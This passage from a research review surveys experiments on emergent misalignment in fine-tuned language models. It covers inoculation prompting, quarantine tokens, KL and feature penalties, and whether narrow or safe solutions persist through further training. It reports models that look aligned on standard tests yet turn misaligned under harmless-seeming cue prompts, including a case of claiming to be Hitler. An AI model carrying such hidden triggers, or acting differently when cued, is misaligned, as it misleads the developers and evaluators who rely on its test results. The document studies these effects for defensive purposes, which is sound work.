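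A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers, in per cent.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
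| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A model trained on data that was 90% insecure code still looked almost entirely safe without the cue. With the cue, some misalignment appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. The average rate of misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, showed the same pattern. It also showed the pattern with a different kind of harmful data, bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

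The content of the good data helps explain these results. Every recipe with fish also contained poison, so nothing in the good examples countered the model's association between the two. The same was true of the clean images in Lubana and colleagues' experiments. Good data that contained the cue, such as safe fish recipes, might have taught the model more.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models only on insecure code, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding cue.

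They describe the 0.41% as evidence that some misalignment remains, since the original GPT-4o had a rate of 0%. They are probably right, because the remaining cases were concentrated in two of the eight questions, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the cue. But with three training runs and 100 answers to each question, 0.41% is only about ten answers, and the correction removed nearly all the misaligned behaviour these tests could find.

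Dubiński and colleagues also cite a less reassuring result. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used chat-like prompts to safety-train models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The safety training seems to have worked mainly in situations similar to those it covered.

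### Triggers left by inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues then returned to the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. After training on it, GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

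They also trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. Entirely harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought misalignment back. A prompt encouraging the model to be politically incorrect had an especially strong effect. The highest rate of misalignment with any prompt they tried was 31%. The harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so their effect must have come from the training on insecure code.

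A third dataset produced the most extreme rates. It mixes 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a preference for Wagner. All 90 ask for the answer in the same unusual format. When asked to give its name in that format, GPT-4.1 trained on this data says it is Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues added the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the training prompt.

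Some other prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models claimed to be Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Dubiński and colleagues present this as an example of how unpredictable the triggers are, but inoculation may not have created this one, because models trained without any inoculation made the claim 69% of the time under the same prompt. The training prompt is a clearer case of a trigger created by inoculation, because models trained without inoculation made the claim 0% of the time under it.

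The choice of training prompt also changed how wide a range of prompts triggered the Hitler persona. When the training prompt asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, no model claimed to be Hitler by default. The persona appeared about 90% of the time with that exact prompt, and otherwise only with prompts close to it in meaning.

### Why Anthropic's results look better

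According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that using inoculation in reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own models reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The tests did not include the training prompt, so they do not rule out that similar prompts would bring the misalignment back. But Dubiński and colleagues think there are also real differences between Anthropic's training and theirs.

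Anthropic's models wrote their own training responses under the inoculation prompt. The prompt already accounts for those responses, so the models should have little left to learn from them. The datasets in the experiments above mostly came from other models. To test whether this difference mattered, Dubiński and colleagues had models give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. A model would learn almost nothing from its own unfiltered output, so they filtered the answers by an arbitrary rule, such as rejecting any that contained a word beginning with "a". They then trained each model either on its own answers or on another model's. These are the percentages of answers that were misaligned when the training prompt was present at test time.

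| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1 | 16.1 |

Training models on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat and Qwen3-32B hardly at all. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave no misaligned responses under prompts that resembled the training prompt or asked for the opposite. In the educational code experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses under the classroom cue 8.0% of the time when trained on code from Claude and 0% when trained on its own code. A repeat that generated the code slightly differently gave almost the same result.

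Another experiment fits the idea that the learning depends on how surprising the training answers are. Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by how unlikely they were under DeepSeek-V3.1. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on the most likely answers, 0.2% of its responses under the training prompt were misaligned. The rate rose to 8.7% at the fourth level and was 7.4% at the fifth. Qwen3-32B showed a similar rise.

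Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which may help the prompt explain the behaviour. For example, a model might write that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's wrong answers together with such reasoning, its rate under the training prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment. But the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the empty tags, so much of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning.

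Finally, models may associate cheating on tasks with evil less strongly than they do insecure code or Nazism, so cheating could be easier to explain away. An Anthropic experiment supports at least part of this account. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added an inoculation prompt to existing responses and used them for supervised fine-tuning, misalignment remained, especially on agent tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues say that all three remedies can still be useful to a developer who knows their limits, because they often remove misalignment under ordinary prompts and also reduce it when the cues are present. They describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they did not test full reinforcement learning.

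### Teaching the model a new word

If ordinary words in the training prompt become triggers, a developer could try a word that no one else uses. A made-up word cannot explain anything by itself, though, because the model has no associations with it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore taught a model the word's meaning first. Their method has three stages:

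1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Train the model on synthetic documents in which AI systems give harmful responses in a "quarantine" context marked by that token, and behave well everywhere else.
2. Fine-tune the model on harmful data, with a system prompt that uses the token to place it in that context.
3. Test the model without the token.

The developer can also stop the finished model from generating the token, so that it can't put itself into the quarantine context.

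The experiment trained a 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 on about 300 million tokens of these documents. The harmful fine-tuning data was risky advice about money, health and extreme sports. In some versions of the data, the answers also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, which the model was supposed to keep. After fine-tuning, the model gave risky advice in 21% of tests and showed broader misalignment in 17%. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model that had not been trained on the documents.

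An unusual training prompt was not enough to reduce misalignment. The same system prompts did not reduce it in a model that had never learned from the documents what the token meant. But documents in which the quarantine context only made an AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment somewhat. Part of the effect may therefore come from teaching the model that its behaviour can depend on the token, whatever the behaviour is.

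Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better overall. It reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment about as much, and the harmless styles carried over as well or better. The results were closer in reinforcement learning. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded only risky advice, every run with the best mix of documents stayed close to zero without the token, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When they also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. Formatting instructions had then become a trigger too, so the models trained on the documents were more misaligned whenever a question included them. This barely happened with inoculation prompting.

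The new token did not prevent other triggers from working either. O'Brien and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with system prompts that did not contain the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, in "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| The same, in "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| The same, in "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

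Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The documents had given the token a meaning that ordinary words also have, so those words could then replace it.

The method was also hard to scale. The same recipe did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Training the 120-billion-parameter model on six times as many documents made it more misaligned, perhaps because they included more descriptions of bad behaviour.

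### A habit behind a switch

This evidence mostly supports the fourth possible result of a changed signal, in which a behaviour remains in some contexts. In these language models, prompts like the training prompts turn on the bad behaviour, whereas the bird classifier's switch turned on the good behaviour.

If a model misbehaves when someone repeats "You are a malicious, evil assistant", that is only weak evidence of such a switch, because the model may be following the instruction. The harmless prompts are better evidence, since they didn't cause misbehaviour in models without the harmful training. They also bring back more than the narrow behaviour in the data. For example, a cue from programming can lead to extreme political views or dangerous advice.

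How strongly a trait returns after inoculation prompting seems to depend more on the model's internal state than on the prompt's exact wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations of Qwen2.5 models, just before they responded, under the training prompt and under other prompts. The trait returned more strongly when the activations were more similar, and this similarity predicted its return better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning did. The result is only a correlation, found in two model sizes and for two behaviours. Patching activations from the training prompt into a run with a neutral prompt could test whether they cause the trait to return.

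If this is right, a developer should be able to make fewer prompts trigger the trait by training the model on good behaviour under prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes training of this kind, in which examples with the unwanted trait get the inoculation prompt, and clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or prompts that ask for the opposite of the trait. This should make the model less likely to treat every such prompt as a trigger, much as training on balanced groups should make an image classifier less likely to rely on the background.

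Still, a narrower trigger is hard to tell from no trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found no misalignment under the classroom cue when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own insecure code, presented as educational. Perhaps the prompt explained the code so well that the model never learned the broader habit. Or the model may have learned the habit with a trigger that they did not try. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were harmful would have even less idea which triggers to test.

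## Does a forced solution last once the extra signal is removed?

Penalties, like inoculation prompts, are often temporary. A developer may use one to keep a model from learning an unwanted solution, then later train it without the penalty. In the clearest experiment, researchers used a penalty to force a language model into a narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and kept training on the same data, the model went back to the broader solution. Whether a solution survives other kinds of further training seems to depend on how strongly that training works against it.

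### Forcing a model to be bad only at medicine

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as a choice between two solutions that both fit the data. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to behave badly in general. The work first appeared in a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

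Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time, so the model had learned the general solution.

Mixing in good advice on other topics did not make the model learn the narrow solution. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The broad misalignment disappeared at a ratio of 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

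The researchers therefore penalised changes outside medicine directly:

loss = cross-entropy on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

GPT-4o produced the text on other topics by turning each medical question, with its correct and incorrect answers, into a closely parallel example in a field such as finance. The KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities on a mixture of these correct and incorrect answers. It does not cover the medical answers, so training can still change those.

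With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

### Which solution fits the data better?

To compare the solutions, Soligo and colleagues froze the original model and trained small additions at layer 24 of 48. One was a steering vector, a vector added to the model's activations. The others were low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights, with rank 1 or rank 32. For each, the researchers trained a general version and, using the KL penalty, a narrow one.

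They first measured efficiency by multiplying the learned weights by different factors and recording the training loss at each resulting norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

A model with two weights shows what efficiency means here. Let g be the weight on a general tendency to behave badly and n the weight on a tendency that applies only to medicine:

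score on medical questions = 2g + n

score on other questions = 2g

The answer is bad when the score is above 1. The factor of 2 represents the general tendency's larger effect per unit of weight. A medical score of 4 requires a norm of 4 using only n, but a norm of 2 using only g. However, the small model leaves out part of the result, because its narrow solution could fit the data just as well with a large enough norm.

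Next they tested stability by adding noise to the learned weights:

new weights = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

Here x is the learned vector or matrix, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, the total length stays the same, so the test changes only the direction. At every noise level and for all three kinds of addition, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

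The 2026 paper adds that, for a given norm, the general solution has a greater effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text. The research update also reports that the general solution moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply.

### A model that only looks narrow

Scaling up the learned weights can also reveal a solution that a penalty suppressed but did not remove. Some models trained with a weak KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but showed emergent misalignment when the researchers scaled up the weights. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not show it even after scaling.

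In the small model, a weak penalty might leave g at 0.3. The score on other questions is then 0.6 and the answers look fine, but doubling the weights raises the score to 1.2. If a strong penalty leaves g at 0.02, doubling the weights raises the score only from 0.04 to 0.08.

The weakly penalised models resemble those of Dubiński and colleagues, which passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue. Scaling removes the need to guess the cue, but it requires access to the learned weights and could miss a behaviour that depends on a very specific context.

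### Removing the penalty

Soligo and colleagues then took narrow solutions, removed the KL term and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution. During training, the steering vector moved back towards the general one.

Scaling these strongly penalised solutions had not exposed general misalignment, so the model probably learned the general solution afresh rather than uncovering one that the penalty had hidden. The bird classifier reverted in the same way when the penalty on its background weight ended.

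The reversion also suggests that the narrow solution is not a stationary point of the ordinary loss. If it were, the gradient there would be zero, and gradient descent would not have moved the model away from it.

The change also works in the other direction. When the researchers added the KL penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, it eventually learned the narrow one. They did not find this surprising, since the penalty pushes hard against the general solution. But it means the final solution depended more on the loss used at the end of training than on which solution the model learned first.

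*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) calls the KL defence fragile because of this reversion. That is fair if someone might train the model further on similar harmful data. If training stops when the penalty is removed, the weights don't change and the model remains narrow. The experiment doesn't show how unrelated training would affect the model.

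### Why might the general solution be easier?

One explanation, suggested by Turner, is that a narrow solution needs a condition, "only if the question is medical", that may sometimes fail. Cross-entropy penalizes such failures heavily because the loss on a response is minus the logarithm of its probability.

Suppose the narrow model recognises 98% of medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on those, but only 0.001 on the 2% it misses. The general model has no condition and always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its average loss is

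0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 6.9 ≈ 0.19

compared with about 0.11 for the general model. Most of the narrow model's loss comes from the few questions it missed.

Turner did not claim that this happens, and when he proposed it, the researchers had not yet measured whether the extra loss was concentrated in a few examples. One reason for doubt is that language models recognise medical questions very easily. A model could also treat every doubtful case as medical without starting to praise dictators. But perhaps the condition does not have to fail at the end of training. A simple, general tendency may work well early in training, while a conditional one takes longer to improve, and by then the general one already fits most of the data.

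The way the researchers made the data may also explain the result. GPT-4o wrote all the bad answers under a shared prompt that asked for subtle misalignment. A model could reproduce the answers well by learning that short instruction, and it would have to learn an extra condition to apply it only in medicine. If so, the data favour a general trait, and the result is weaker evidence about how models generalise from mistakes made in other ways.

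Machine-written data cannot fully explain broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most down-voted answers produced broad misalignment. The most up-voted ones also produced some, though less, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training.

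The outcome also depends on which layers training can change. Soligo reports similar results when adapters were added to every layer. With a single adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31, the model could learn a narrow solution without any penalty, but it gave little bad medical advice. Training many times on the same handful of examples could also produce a narrow solution, but again the model gave little bad medical advice.

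Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested them as predictions. Efficiency and stability describe the solution a model has learned, but developers can't yet use them to predict which solution it will learn.

### Other ways to reach a narrow solution

Independent groups have tested KL penalties and other ways of preventing emergent misalignment, but apparently not the reversion. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods that use a limited amount of data showing good behaviour. Adding these data to the training mix was not enough, while a simple KL penalty on the same data did better than more sophisticated methods. The penalty probably works better than adding the data because an added example only makes one answer more probable, while the penalty keeps the model's probabilities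 for all the alternatives close to their original values. All the methods traded some capability for alignment.

The choice of text used to compute the KL penalty makes a large difference. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad medical advice, with one run per method.

| Method | General questions | Medical questions |
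|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 5% ordinary helpful data added | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| 5% selected helpful data added | 1.48 | 52.35 |

This KL penalty also limited the medical behaviour, because it worked against the answers the model was supposed to learn. It can also block harmless learning. In one task, the model had to do algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic test, which involved answering questions in Faroese.

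Adding data gave the best result in the table, even though mixing in data failed in the other two studies. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that were much less probable under misaligned models than under the original model, and they removed refusals. These examples oppose the general solution more directly than random good advice does. Kaczér and colleagues also used a different model and measure of success from Soligo and colleagues, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

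Zhang and colleagues tried to reach another solution by varying only the learning rate over time. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no meaningful case of a run that was clearly better aligned than another despite having a lower training loss. This fits the idea that ordinary training strongly favours the general solution, although they tested only one dataset this way.

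Early stopping looks more promising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Every model that Soligo and colleagues tested did, but they had designed their datasets to produce the effect more reliably.

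However, a model whose training stops early may not have a narrow solution. In the two-weight model, ordinary training might have reached g = 0.42 and n = 0.21. The medical score is 1.05, so the medical answers are bad, while the score on other questions is 0.84, so those answers still look fine. The model is nevertheless well on its way to the general solution. The scaling test could help distinguish it from a model with a narrow solution.

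### When the penalty stays but the behaviour returns

The solution may not last even if the extra signal stays in place. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised internal features of Llama 3.1 8B instead of its outputs. They first looked for SAE features at layer 20 that differed between the original model and a misaligned version. They kept 20 features that could be steered both to cause misalignment in the original model and to reduce it in the misaligned one.

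During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, a penalty discouraged these features from moving in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty cut misalignment on general questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of responses became incoherent. A weaker penalty, tested on six kinds of bad advice, reduced misalignment by 93% on average with little loss of quality.

When training continued for more epochs with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned. To test whether later layers had learned to work around the blocked features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and repeated the training, but misalignment still came back. Replacing the trained model's layer 20 activations with the original model's at each generated token eliminated the misalignment, which supports the view that the problem was already present by layer 20.

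A new search at layer 20 found other features that could control misalignment in the retrained model. Penalising these as well as the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower in further long runs. The model had therefore probably learned to use features that the first penalty did not cover. A KL penalty on outputs is harder to avoid because it applies whichever features produce the answer. However, it covers only the kinds of text on which the developer computes it.

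*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar erosion with four other defences. The defences delayed the loss of safety during fine-tuning, but attacks succeeded more often with more epochs of training. Without a defence, training Llama 3.1 8B on harmful data raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. The trend was the same but milder with mathematics and programming data.

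### Does a solution survive unrelated training?

These experiments continue to train on data that favour the unwanted solution, whereas ordinary further training may apply much less pressure towards it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) took models trained to resist cues in the prompt and fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more prone to follow cues, so some of that loss reflected general drift rather than a return to the old solution. After subtracting the original model's increase, the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

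*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) builds such a comparison into its measure. It trains models for safety and then for helpfulness, and calculates the share of the safety gain that remains:

share kept = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If a model scored 40 on safety after helpfulness training only, 80 after safety training only and 70 after both, the share of the safety gain that persisted would be (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 75%. The study reports that the safety gains persisted through helpfulness training.

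An earlier paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), gives more reason to doubt that a forced solution lasts. It argues that models return quickly to their pretraining behaviour when later training opposes their post-training. The two results are compatible if helpfulness training puts only weak pressure on the safe behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that behaviours written directly into the weights faded more when later training pushed harder against them, even though the edits stayed almost intact.

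A solution can also appear more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so the protection had apparently come from the superficial difference in length.
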